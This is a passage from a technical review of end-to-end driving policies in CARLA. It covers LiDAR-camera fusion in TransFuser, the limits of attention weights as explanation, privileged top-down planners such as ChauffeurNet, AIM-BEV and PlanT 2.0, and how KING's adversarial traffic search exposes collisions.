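LiDAR made almost no difference in *NAVSIM*. In this benchmark, the policy plans a path from one moment in a recorded drive, and the next four seconds are simulated while the other traffic follows the recording. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision. A model that received only the car's own motion and the navigation goal scored 66, so the cameras clearly mattered. The benchmark doesn't count some collisions from behind, and *NAVSIM* suggests this makes the wide front view more important than the LiDAR's all-round coverage. Because the test is so short and the other traffic never reacts, it also provides little evidence about whether LiDAR prevents errors that build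 up over a drive.

Adding LiDAR to a camera-based driving policy can lower its score. In *NAVSIM*, TransFuser scored 79.1 when its LiDAR was limited to 16 metres in every direction, while the camera-only model scored 83.8. *NAVSIM* suggests that the shorter range may have made the auxiliary tasks too simple to teach the network much, because the map and vehicle predictions cover the same area as the LiDAR grid.

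The TransFuser v6 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, gives the best evidence that LiDAR helps in normal driving. Adding LiDAR raised the success rate on Bench2Drive from 79.5% to 85.6%. It also raised the Longest6 v2 score by nine points, but this gain is less certain because the LiDAR version's scores had a standard deviation of 7 points between training runs. Adding both LiDAR and radar gave a Longest6 v2 score of 54, only slightly better than the 52 from adding either one.

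*ManeuverFlow* (2026), a study of how to evaluate and refine planned paths, builds on both TransFuser and Latent TransFuser, but their inputs have changed since 2022. The LiDAR grid now extends 32 metres in every direction, with 25-centimetre cells, and keeps only points above a height of 0.2 metres. A learned template has replaced Latent TransFuser's fixed coordinate grid, and both models receive the car's speed and acceleration. Results for the 2022 versions may not apply to these newer ones.

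### What the attention weights record

Chitta and colleagues counted how often tokens from one sensor attended to tokens from the other. In intersection scenes from two CARLA towns, they selected the 66 image tokens and 24 LiDAR tokens most likely to contain traffic lights and vehicles. For each token, they found the five tokens with the highest attention weights and checked whether at least one belonged to the other sensor. The table shows the range of results across the four attention heads at each stage. The last row shows the calculated result for five tokens picked at random from all 174.

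| Fusion stage | Image tokens with a LiDAR token in their top five | LiDAR tokens with an image token in their top five |
|---|---|---|
| First | Almost 100% | 0 to 1.5% |
| Second | 40 to almost 100% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Third | 8 to almost 100% | 98 to almost 100% |
| Fourth | 78 to 90% | 90 to almost 100% |
| Random choice | 90% | 99% |

LiDAR tokens hardly attend to the image in the first two stages, but nearly all of them do in the last two. This may be because early image features describe edges and textures, which may be of little use in a top-down grid until later layers turn them into features that describe objects.

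Tokens with no preference for either sensor would produce figures at least as high as those in the fourth stage. This random baseline weakens Chitta and colleagues' interpretation of the fourth stage as evidence that TransFuser combines the sensors effectively. The near-zero figures in the first two stages are more informative because they are far below the baseline. The 2021 model offers better evidence of strong cross-attention. For 63% of its image tokens and 78% of its LiDAR tokens, all of the top five tokens belonged to the other sensor, compared with about 3% by chance.

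A high attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the planned path. The weight multiplies a value vector, which may contain little useful information, and later layers may not use the result. The evidence comes mostly from language models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of an input's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) changed the weights inside trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights were only a noisy predictor of an input's importance.

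Other researchers dispute the stronger claim. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which found that the substituted weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is wrong and that the effective part of the weights, once isolated, helps cause a language model's output. But TransFuser's statistics use the raw weights without isolating that part. They show which connections may carry information, but measuring how much the path depends on an input or connection requires changing the input or cutting the connection.

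### How an error in one sensor can reach the other branch

A LiDAR fault can enter the image branch from the first stage onwards, because image tokens draw on LiDAR tokens there. The depth and pixel-class predictions could then be wrong even if the camera works. A camera fault can enter the LiDAR branch, mostly in the third and fourth stages, and disturb the predicted map and vehicle positions even if every laser point is correct. Either fault can also affect the predicted path without passing through attention, because the two branches' 512-number vectors are added together.

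The low figures in the early stages don't rule out that camera information reaches the LiDAR tokens there. They cover only the five highest weights in the last of four attention layers. Softmax also gives every other token some weight, and an earlier layer may already have mixed in image information.

The same connections can also let one sensor compensate for the other. If the image is too dark to show a parked car, LiDAR features can add information about the car to the image branch. But the 2022 design has no separate step that estimates whether a sensor is working and excludes it if it isn't. The network would have to learn to give a failed sensor's tokens little weight and to compensate in the final sum. The data augmentation that Chitta and colleagues describe, a random rotation of the sensor inputs by up to 20 degrees, provides no examples of a failed sensor.

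With both sensors working, Chitta and colleagues also tested one-way fusion by removing the connection that adds the transformers' output back to one of the branches. The model scored 46.4 on Longest6 when information flowed only from LiDAR to camera, and 48.0 when it flowed only from camera to LiDAR. Two-way fusion scored 49.5 to 56.7 across its three training runs, and late fusion, which exchanges no information before the final sum, scored 33.3 to 40.6. One direction appears to provide much of the benefit, but the evidence is weak because each one-way model was trained only once. Late fusion also lacks the transformers' extra layers, which could explain part of its lower score.

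Removing the early fusion stages made little clear difference to the driving score. A model that fused the sensors only at the last stage scored 49.4, and one that fused them at the last two stages scored 53.5. In the first two stages, nearly all image tokens had a LiDAR token among their five most-attended tokens in most heads, but this frequent cross-attention did not measurably improve the driving score. Without those stages, LiDAR faults would stay out of the early image features but could still enter at the later stages and in the final sum.

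## Policies that drive from a bird's-eye-view semantic map

Some driving policies take a semantic map of the scene from above as input instead of raw sensor data. A perception program or the simulator supplies the map, and the network only has to plan a path through it. Researchers use these policies to study planning separately from perception. Failures with an error-free map are usually attributed to bad planning, though the map may also have left out something the planner needed.

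### ChauffeurNet and the limits of plain imitation

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is an early example, a network trained on about 60 days of recorded expert driving. Its input is a stack of top-down images of 400 by 400 pixels, at 20 centimetres per pixel. The images show lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the car's own past positions and a box for every other road user. The boxes and traffic lights are shown at 0.2-second intervals over the past second. On a real car, a separate perception system using lasers and cameras supplied the objects, so ChauffeurNet was not a privileged planner.

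Even with this much data and no camera images to interpret, a network trained by plain imitation would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. Bansal and colleagues therefore added synthetic perturbations to the training data. They took a recorded trajectory, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. The network could then learn to recover from positions that the expert never occupied. Perturbing a top-down drawing only requires redrawing the scene, whereas perturbing camera recordings would require images from a place where the camera never was.

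Some of the invented trajectories hit other vehicles or leave the road. The researchers kept them because they had also added losses that penalise such outcomes directly, including a collision loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{collision} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B(x,y)\, Obj(x,y)$$

Here $B$ is the predicted probability that the car's outline covers a pixel, $Obj$ is 1 where another road user stands and 0 elsewhere, and $WH$ is the number of pixels. Unlike TransFuser's waypoint loss, the collision loss depends directly on whether the predicted outline overlaps another road user. Expert driving contains no collisions, so without the invented collisions, a network that copies it well would soon learn little from this loss. Training for the final model also ignored the imitation losses on a random half of the examples, which reduced the pressure to copy bad trajectories.

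Bansal and colleagues compared five models on 20 simulated variations of each situation. The final model hit a parked car in 10% of runs, while the other four hit it about half the time. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the plain imitation model never recovered, a model trained with only perturbations added recovered in half the runs, and the final model always recovered. The final model was not the best behind a slow car, where it sometimes swerved too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

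The final model also drove a real car at a private test facility, according to Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018). In open-loop tests, however, the plain imitation model matched the recorded driving more closely than the final model did.

### AIM-BEV: a grid drawn from the true state

Hanselmann and colleagues built AIM-BEV, one of the two policies they attacked in *KING*. Its input is a grid of 192 by 192 cells at 5 cells per metre, the same resolution as ChauffeurNet's. The grid covers a 38.4-metre square ahead of the car and to each side. A renderer draws its three channels (road, lanes and moving obstacles) from the simulator's map and the true position of every vehicle.

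*Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes the rest of the policy. A small convolutional network, MobileNetV3-Small, converts the grid into 512 numbers, and three more layers reduce these to 64. The policy then adds one number that indicates whether the car should stop for a red light. As in the 2022 TransFuser, a GRU then predicts four waypoints, and two PID controllers follow them. The goal location is at least 7.5 metres ahead.

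For driving in CARLA, AIM-BEV has a fourth channel for pedestrians. The simplified simulator used for the adversarial searches has no pedestrians or traffic lights, so that channel stays empty and the red-light number stays at zero.

AIM-BEV learned from 91,000 examples, or 12.6 hours of expert driving, with the same $L_1$ waypoint loss as TransFuser. In half of the examples, the researchers rotated the grid, waypoints and goal together by up to 20 degrees to teach the policy to return to its lane.

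### PlanT 2.0: a list of objects

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a privileged planner that receives a list of boxes instead of a grid. Each box has a position, size, heading and speed, and belongs to one of six classes: vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, static objects, traffic lights and stop signs. For a traffic light or stop sign, the box marks the line where the car has to stop. The network converts each box into a token, using separate learned weights for each class, and a transformer then relates the tokens to one another.

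Boxes describe roads poorly, so PlanT 2.0 also receives a top-down road map. It covers 64 by 64 metres in half-metre cells and distinguishes background, road, solid lane lines and broken lane lines. A convolutional network compresses this map into a single token. Two more tokens represent the next 20 metres of the route and the speed limit. The model outputs 20 path points for steering and 8 waypoints, covering two seconds, for speed.

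In AIM-BEV's grid, two touching cars merge into one shape, while a list of objects keeps them separate and can attach a speed to each. A list can also cover long distances compactly. PlanT 2.0 receives objects up to 100 metres ahead and 50 metres behind or to the side. A grid of that area at AIM-BEV's resolution would need 375,000 cells, about ten times as many as AIM-BEV has. However, a grid can represent any shape, and its size doesn't depend on how many objects are in the scene. The transformer's computation grows with the square of the number of objects, so adding every fence and kerb to PlanT 2.0's list would require much more computation.

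### Maps that the policy has to infer

AIM-BEV and PlanT 2.0 get their inputs from the simulator, but LAV, the camera-LiDAR policy from the earlier Longest6 comparison, has to build its map from sensor data. *Learning from All Vehicles* (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022) describes the process. A network first sorts the pixels from three cameras into five classes: vehicle, pedestrian, road, lane marking and background. The software then finds the image pixel that matches each laser point and attaches that pixel's class scores to the point, a method called PointPainting. A second network converts the painted points into a top-down grid of features with 25-centimetre cells, and is trained to predict roads, lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians from it.

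For LAV, Chen and Krähenbühl first trained a privileged planner on the simulator's correct labels, using the trajectories of all nearby vehicles as examples. They then trained a second planner to reproduce the first one's output from the inferred features. Only the second planner drives, and it scored 61.9 on the CARLA leaderboard.

Perception errors can therefore return. If the camera network mistakes a dark car for road, the laser points on that car carry the wrong label into the grid. The points still mark a raised surface, so the second network may detect the car anyway. LAV also checks its planned path against the predicted paths of the vehicles it has detected, but this check leaves out any vehicle it missed. Another safeguard, a network that brakes for red lights and hazards, uses only camera images, so LiDAR can't help it when the cameras fail.

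An empty cell in an inferred map may mean either clear road or an area the sensors can't reach. AIM-BEV's grid doesn't have this ambiguity because it is drawn from true positions, so even a car hidden behind a lorry appears. *Learning by Watching* (2021) addresses the problem in inferred maps by adding a visibility map, an extra layer that marks the areas the car did not directly perceive.

Some policies combine sensor data with privileged input. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) uses a camera and a LiDAR, but also receives 25 points spaced 2 metres apart along the centre of its lane. These points come from the simulator's map and the car's true position, so the policy would still have the exact shape of the next 50 metres of lane if both sensors failed.

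### The argument from perfect perception

The case for using privileged planners to study driving failures has three steps:

1. A planner that receives the simulator's true state makes no sensing errors.
2. A map seen from above suits vehicle motion, so the input format does not make planning harder.
3. The failures that remain therefore belong to planning.

Gerstenecker and colleagues chose a privileged planner partly because a sensor-based policy's perception module makes the root cause of a failure uncertain. Hanselmann and colleagues called it surprising that policies with privileged maps were so brittle when traffic behaved unusually.

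### How much perfect perception removes

Using the true state eliminates missed detections, false detections and sensor noise, but the state is only as accurate as the simulator's records. CARLA reports the wrong sizes for static objects, so Gerstenecker and colleagues had to replace those values in their training data.

Designers also choose which objects to include in the input. PlanT 2.0's list includes pedestrians only while they are moving. In CARLA's pedestrian scenarios, the pedestrian doesn't cross until the car comes closer, so a cautious policy that could detect the waiting pedestrian might stop and wait forever. The list includes static objects only if they belong to a construction site, because no others matter in CARLA's standard scenarios. These choices make sense for the benchmark, but they omit a person standing still in the road from an input that is supposed to be perfect.

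PlanT 2.0 and the 2024 TransFuser++ learned from similar data recorded with the same expert, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much error-free input helps. The long-route score below is the driving score adjusted so that driving farther doesn't lower it.

| Driver | Input | Success rate on Bench2Drive | Adjusted score on 12 km routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ (2024 update) | Camera and LiDAR | 67.3% | 4.9 |
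| PlanT 2.0 | Object list and road map | 83.8% | 28.6 |
| Expert | True state | 92.3% | 61.6 |

PlanT 2.0 closes about two thirds of the gap between TransFuser++ and the expert on Bench2Drive, and about 40% on the long routes. This improvement can't all be attributed to perfect perception, because the two policies also produce their plans differently. With an output design close to that of TransFuser++, PlanT 2.0 scored only 10.2 on the long routes, so most of its lead there may come from its output format.

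AIM-BEV's results also suggest that error-free input doesn't guarantee good driving. AIM-BEV scored 35.4 on Longest6, while single copies of the 2022 TransFuser and Latent TransFuser scored about 42 from sensor data. But AIM-BEV had less than half as much training data and a much smaller encoder, so the lower score doesn't show that the map hurt its driving.

### What a top-down map fits, and what it omits

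The second step of the argument has a sound geometric basis, because a top-down grid has a fixed scale and a left turn keeps its shape wherever it appears. Hanselmann and colleagues said they used a top-down map because it matches vehicle motion in this way, but they didn't compare AIM-BEV with a version that used labels in the camera's perspective.

AIM-BEV's grid can match the geometry of the road, but it shows a single moment and contains no speeds. Suppose the car is travelling at 4 metres per second, with another car 5 metres ahead in the same lane. The grid is identical whether the other car is also moving at 4 metres per second or has stopped, because it occupies the same cells in both cases.

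A careful driver would treat these scenes differently. In scene A, the driver keeps going, and the fourth waypoint, two seconds away, lies 8 metres ahead. In scene B, the driver brakes and stops after 4 metres. AIM-BEV has to give the same answer $y$ to both. If scene A makes up 80% of the training examples with this grid, the average loss for that waypoint is

$$0.8\,|y-8| + 0.2\,|y-4|$$

The loss is lowest at $y = 8$, where it equals 0.8. At the average position, 7.2 metres, it is 1.28. Training therefore favours the more common case, and in scene B the policy plans to drive through a stopped car. It replans at every step, so it may still brake once the gap is small enough that most training examples with that gap involve stopping. It would then be responding to distance alone.

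PlanT 2.0 can tell these scenes apart because each box has a speed, and ChauffeurNet can because it receives a second of past boxes. Other pairs of scenes look the same to them, too:

| Two scenes that differ only in | AIM-BEV in CARLA | PlanT 2.0 | ChauffeurNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the car ahead is moving | Same input | Different | Different |
| Whether its brake lights have just come on | Same input | Same input | Same input |
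| Whether a van-sized vehicle is an ambulance | Same input | Different | Same input |
| Whether a pedestrian is standing in the road | Different | Same input | Different |
| Whether a fallen tree blocks the lane | Same input | Same input | Same input, unless the perception system reports the tree as a road user |

A camera could record all of these differences except the first, which a single image shows only indirectly. A camera-based policy can therefore receive useful information that a privileged planner lacks, although the policy may not learn to use it.

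Adding missing information about the car's own motion can make a policy drive worse. Bansal and colleagues found that a network given the car's past motion can learn to continue that motion instead of responding to the scene. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and then never stop when it drives by itself. To discourage this, they removed the past positions from half of the training examples. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's own speed out of PlanT 2.0 because including it lowered overall performance in preliminary experiments.

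### Whether the remaining failures belong to planning

On some rural roads with a fence along the right side, PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hits the fence while making room for oncoming cars. The expert avoids this because it takes the fence into account, but PlanT 2.0 receives no information about fences. A better planning network with the same input would still have no direct way to detect the fence.

Evidence about AIM-BEV is less clear. Hanselmann and colleagues found that it has many of the same kinds of collision as the 2021 TransFuser, such as unsafe merging and driving into intersections when other cars fail to yield. They inferred that this was due to the narrow range of traffic in the training data. However, neither policy receives the speeds of other vehicles, which could also explain the shared collisions.

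Changing only the training while keeping the input fixed can help separate these explanations. The ChauffeurNet comparison did this, and collisions with parked cars fell sharply, which shows that many of those failures came from training. Retraining AIM-BEV on difficult traffic also reduced its collisions without changing its grid, so missing information can't explain all of its failures either. The collisions that remain after retraining are harder to explain, because they could come from the missing speeds, too little training data or a situation that no driver could have escaped.

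## Adversarial traffic tested on both kinds of policy

In CARLA's ordinary traffic, cars keep close to the centre of their lanes and stop where they are supposed to, so a policy can finish many routes without learning to cope with drivers who do neither. Hanselmann and colleagues designed KING to test policies in less orderly traffic. It starts from a drive without a crash and reruns it with altered traffic until the policy collides or time runs out. The researchers used it to attack AIM-BEV, the privileged planner with the error-free map, and the 2021 TransFuser, which has a single camera and LiDAR.

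### How KING moves the other cars

Each drive lasts up to 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps of a quarter of a second. At every step, KING sets two numbers for each adversarial car, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. With four adversarial cars, KING adjusts 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers. The starting values come from the expert, which first drives each adversarial car along its own route near the policy's route without hitting anything.

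A kinematic bicycle model turns these numbers into movement. This simplified model of a car treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that the tyres never slip. In its standard form, a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\psi$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and front-wheel angle $\delta$ moves as follows in a step of length $\Delta t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos(\psi_t + \beta_t)\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin(\psi_t + \beta_t)\,\Delta t$$

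$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v_t}{l_r}\sin(\beta_t)\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \beta_t = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta_t\right)$$

Here $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The model rules out some impossible attacks. For example, a stationary car can't turn, because the change in its heading is proportional to its speed. Hanselmann and colleagues used parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to CARLA's default car, and prevented the adversaries from reversing.

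### The three-part cost

KING adjusts the 640 numbers to lower a cost $\mathcal{C}$, which depends on the whole drive $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{S}) = \phi^{ego}_{col}(\mathcal{S}) + \lambda\,\phi^{adv}_{col}(\mathcal{S}) + \gamma\,\phi^{adv}_{dev}(\mathcal{S})$$

The first term draws an adversary towards the car under test, called the ego car. Hanselmann and colleagues define it as the average gap between the ego car's outline and that of the closest adversary:

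$$\phi^{ego}_{col}(\mathcal{S}) = \min_{i}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(s^0_t, s^i_t)$$

In this formula, $s^0_t$ is the state of the ego car at step $t$, $s^i_t$ is the state of adversary $i$, and $d$ is the distance between the nearest points of their outlines. Suppose two adversaries stay 6 and 15 metres from the ego car on average. Only the 6-metre distance counts, so the search tries to bring that car closer and leaves the other alone. This discourages attacks in which every car on the road converges on the ego car.

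The second term keeps the adversaries apart. It takes the smallest gap between any two of them during the drive, caps it at 1.25 metres and reverses the sign. A gap of half a metre gives −0.5, and any gap of 1.25 metres or more gives the minimum, −1.25. The third term keeps the adversaries on the road with a penalty that grows large when a corner of a car comes within about half a metre of the edge. With four adversaries, the weights are $\lambda = 3$ and $\gamma = 20$.

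The two penalties make the search more successful, because a collision counts only if the adversaries stay on the road and don't hit one another. With four adversaries, KING found valid collisions in 60% of scenes using only the first term and in 79% using all three.

### The shortcut through vehicle motion

To decide how to change the 640 numbers, KING calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number on the cost. A car driving in a straight line shows how this works. Its motion reduces to two updates with $\Delta t = 0.25$ seconds:

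$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.25\,a_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.25\,v_t$$

Raising the acceleration by 1 m/s² in the first step makes the car 0.25 m/s faster. Over the remaining 79 steps, that extra speed carries it 79 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 4.9 metres farther. The same change halfway through, in step 41, moves the final position by only 2.4 metres, and in the last step it has no effect on position. If the adversary finished five metres behind the ego car, a gradient update would therefore mainly increase the throttle early in the drive.

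But the ego car may react. If the policy registers the faster car and brakes, its own final position changes too. With $x^0$ for the ego car and $x^1$ for the adversary, the effect on the gap between them has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{da^1_0}\left(x^0_{80} - x^1_{80}\right) = \underbrace{\frac{dx^0_{80}}{da^1_0}}_{\text{the policy's reaction}} - \underbrace{4.9}_{\text{the adversary's own motion}}$$

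Calculating the reaction requires derivatives through the policy and through the rendering step that produces its input. The renderer for AIM-BEV's grid is differentiable, but CARLA's camera and LiDAR rendering isn't. KING leaves out the reaction term and computes gradients only through vehicle motion, so it can attack TransFuser as well.

This makes each gradient slightly wrong, but the next rerun includes the policy's actual reaction, and the next gradient is calculated from that rerun. Against AIM-BEV, where both calculations are possible, the shortcut took 1.9 seconds per iteration and the full gradient took 3.3. The limit of 180 seconds per scene therefore allows about 95 iterations with the shortcut and 55 with the full gradient. The shortcut succeeded in 82.5% of scenes and the full gradient in 79.2%, but they did about equally well when given the same number of iterations. Hanselmann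 and colleagues suspect that the policy's reaction will matter more in attacks on policies that are harder to make crash.

### The two policies on fixed routes

The researchers first tested both policies in traffic that KING had not altered. One set of routes came from NEAT, an earlier CARLA driving policy. These routes are 100 metres to 3 kilometres long, and many have little traffic. The other set has 82 routes, each 80 to 100 metres long, through intersections in CARLA's Town10, with 156 other vehicles in the town. On each route, several vehicles enter the intersection from different directions at once.

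| Driver | NEAT route completion | NEAT infraction score | NEAT driving score | NEAT collision rate | Town10 driving score | Town10 collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-BEV | 96.8% | 0.95 | 92.2 | 2.4% | 86.7 | 17.5% |
| TransFuser, 2021 | 99.3% | 0.78 | 77.6 | 11.9% | 80.0 | 17.5% |
| Expert | 99.8% | 1.00 | 99.8 | 0% | 92.8 | 3.7% |

AIM-BEV had fewer collisions than TransFuser on the NEAT routes, though both policies' collision rates had a standard deviation of about 4 points over three evaluations. In the dense intersections, AIM-BEV no longer had fewer collisions. It still had the higher driving score there, so something other than the share of routes with a collision must explain the difference. Traffic lights are a plausible reason, because AIM-BEV receives a number indicating when to stop for a red light, while TransFuser has to recognise the light in the camera image.

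### How often the search succeeded

KING and its competitors then attacked AIM-BEV in 80 starting scenes, 20 from each of four CARLA towns. The first five methods in the table are black-box searches, which try out movements and score the results without calculating derivatives through the simulation. CMA-ES, for example, is an evolutionary method that generates new attempts from the most successful earlier ones.

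| Search method | One adversary | Two adversaries | Four adversaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% |
| KING, full gradient | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| KING, with the shortcut | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |

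KING's overall rate of 82.5% is 14 points above that of CMA-ES, the best black-box method. Hanselmann and colleagues report the relative difference, a "20% higher success rate". With four adversaries, random search was the best black-box method, and KING beat it by eight scenes out of 80.

Even random search found a collision in two thirds of the scenes within three minutes of computing per scene, so AIM-BEV can crash without a sophisticated opponent. A cruder test by Hanselmann and colleagues supports this. They took the car that came closest to hitting the ego car and, one or two seconds before that point, randomly shifted it by up to a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 15 degrees. This single change led to collisions in about 43% of scenes, and shifts of up to two metres did so in 55% to 61%.

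The researchers tested TransFuser using KING with four adversaries and reported collisions in at least 80% of scenes. They reported the same figure for AIM-BEV, although their table gives 78.75% (63 of 80 scenes). For both policies, about 20% of all scenes ended in a collision that the expert couldn't avoid either. That leaves avoidable collisions in roughly 60% of scenes, which is a better measure of the policies' weakness than 80%.

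Some of these scenes may count as avoidable only because the expert drives at a different pace from the original policy. The adversaries repeat movements that KING timed to collide with that policy, so the expert can avoid them without responding to the danger.

### Six types of collision

Hanselmann and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the solvable collisions from the attacks on AIM-BEV into six groups by similarity.

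| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins and rear-end collisions | Another car cuts in ahead, or the ego car runs into the car in front | The policy hits a slow car while turning |
| Head-on collisions | The cars meet front to front | The policy turns too wide and hits a car slightly off its lane centre |
| Merging collisions | The cars collide while joining or changing lanes | The policy changes lanes unsafely in a roundabout |
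| Side collisions with oncoming traffic | The cars scrape or strike each other while passing or turning | The policy doesn't yield to a car that turns aggressively |
| T-bone collisions by the ego car | The ego car drives into another car's side | The policy doesn't brake for a car that fails to yield |
| T-bone collisions by the other car | Another car drives into the ego car's side | The policy continues into an intersection when it isn't safe |

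The first two types were the most common for both policies, but all six occurred fairly often. In one scene, an adversarial car stopped inside an intersection, and TransFuser drove into it without slowing down. The car was not hard to detect in principle, but cars in CARLA's ordinary traffic rarely stop there.

### Whether perception was the cause

AIM-BEV crashed even though it had the exact outline of every car within its grid, so these failures can happen without perception errors. This points to weaknesses in prediction and training data. Hanselmann and colleagues blame the narrow range of traffic in the training data.

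The expert's success makes poor prediction another strong candidate explanation for the crashes. The expert can forecast the other cars' paths because it knows the speed, steering and throttle of every car within 30 metres. Hanselmann and colleagues state that both policies receive input from only a single moment, so the policies lack the other cars' speeds. This may have caused some of the crashes, but that is an inference. Attacking PlanT 2.0, the privileged planner that receives the speed of every vehicle, would test it directly.

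"Perfect perception" is also too strong a description of AIM-BEV's input, because its grid covers the road ahead and to each side but not behind. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the model's particular difficulty with merging and lane changes to this forward view. A car approaching from behind in the next lane is missing from the grid. Some merging collisions therefore result from incomplete information about the scene, which is close to a perception failure.

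Perception errors are harder to rule out for TransFuser. It may have crashed because it failed to detect the other car, failed to predict what that car would do, or both. Its collision rate is similar to AIM-BEV's, but that does not show that the two policies crashed for the same reason.

The experiment also does not measure what sensor fusion contributes, because it had no camera-only version of TransFuser. KING tailored a separate set of scenes to each policy. Although its search succeeded against both in about 80% of cases, one policy may still be much harder to crash than the other, for example because the adversaries have to swerve more sharply. A fair test would run the same search separately against versions of one network with and without LiDAR, then compare the success rates and the size of the change needed to cause a crash.

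### The realism objection

Hanselmann and colleagues show KING's adversaries driving into opposing lanes and changing lanes for no apparent reason, including some cars that never interact with the ego car. The cost function permits this because opposing lanes still count as road. A sceptic could argue that real drivers don't behave this way, so a policy's failure to avoid these collisions matters little.

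The researchers reply that they were looking for rare situations and do not expect all their scenes to occur often in daily traffic. They argue that the scenes are diverse, that the expert can solve most of them, and that training on them helps even in CARLA's hand-written scenarios. They could have added a penalty for leaving the lane, but warn that stricter penalties might produce fewer useful scenes and miss unusual dangers.

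Other methods handle this trade-off differently. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes STRIVE, which searches within a learned model of traffic instead of adjusting throttle and steering directly. This should favour manoeuvres like those in the model's training data. *PCASim* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial traffic from prompts, describes another method that explicitly balances realism against attack strength. The paper also says that some existing methods for generating realistic adversarial scenes are inefficient and produce too little variety.

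The objection rules out reading KING's 80% as an accident rate, because nobody knows how often such scenes would arise on a real road. It is less convincing against the claim that the policies have avoidable weaknesses, since a driver should brake for a car that has stopped in an intersection, whatever led it to stop there. The small random shifts described above also weaken the objection, because it is not unusual for a car to be a metre from its expected position. The objection still matters when deciding which failures to address first, since that would require data on how often real drivers behave in each of these ways.

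### TransFuser++ and v6 against drivers who run red lights

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) tested two later TransFuser policies in CARLA against a driver running a red light. They scripted a vehicle to cross an intersection so that the ego car would probably hit it unless the ego car reacted. The vehicle was a car or an ambulance, travelling at one of five speeds from 35 to 55 kilometres per hour. They used four intersections and varied the ego car's distance from the middle of the intersection at the start of the scenario from 20 to 30 metres. All combinations made 160 runs per policy.

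In 160 matched scenarios, TransFuser++, with the weights published for the 2023 model, collided with the vehicle in 48 runs (30%), and TransFuser v6 collided in eight (5%). The difference is large, but the scenarios cover only four intersections and one kind of traffic violation.

TransFuser++ had the most trouble at the intersection where the other vehicle approached from the front instead of the side. Janssen and colleagues suggest that this direction makes the hazard harder to anticipate. The camera and LiDAR overlap in front, so a lack of sensor coverage probably didn't cause these collisions.

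The researchers also added a rule-based safety planner, which took other vehicles' positions from TransFuser++'s own detections and their speeds from the simulator. Collisions with vehicles fell from 48 to five. This is indirect evidence that TransFuser++ had detected the other vehicle well enough to avoid it in most of these runs, but that its planned path didn't properly account for the danger. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the simulator also gave the safety planner an exact map and identified which vehicles were ambulances.

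Camera-LiDAR fusion doesn't explain the improvement from TransFuser++ to v6, because both versions use it. They differ in training data and in the network that plans the path. The standard v6 also has radar, which can measure an object's approach speed in a single reading. That would supply some of the speed information missing from one camera image and one LiDAR scan, but Janssen and colleagues did not test v6 with individual sensors removed.

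The scripted vehicle also followed the same plan against every policy, so a 5% collision rate doesn't show that v6 would withstand an attack designed for it.

Failures can appear unevenly even in scripted traffic. An earlier study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), placed a TransFuser model in merging scenarios and systematically varied the positions and speeds of the vehicles. In one series from a standing start, the policy merged safely in all five repeats at 12 of 13 settings. At the remaining setting, it caused an accident in two of the five repeats, which a test with only a few settings could easily have missed. Some accidents happened after a successful merge, when one of the two cars failed to follow the other at a safe distance.

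### Other drivers under attack

Adversarial traffic also impairs policies without LiDAR. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two camera-based policies, UniAD and VAD, in a closed loop with realistic generated images. Both drove well in steady traffic, but their scores fell notably when the surrounding cars became adversarial. The paper attributes the failures to the other cars' behaviour rather than to image quality.

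*Challenger* (2025) generated adversarial driving videos and used them to test four end-to-end systems. It counted a collision when a system's planned path would hit something within three seconds. Collision rates rose substantially for all four. The test also included ordinary recordings re-rendered with the same software, which helps separate the effect of the adversarial traffic from that of the artificial video. But the test was open loop, so the systems could not correct a bad plan later.

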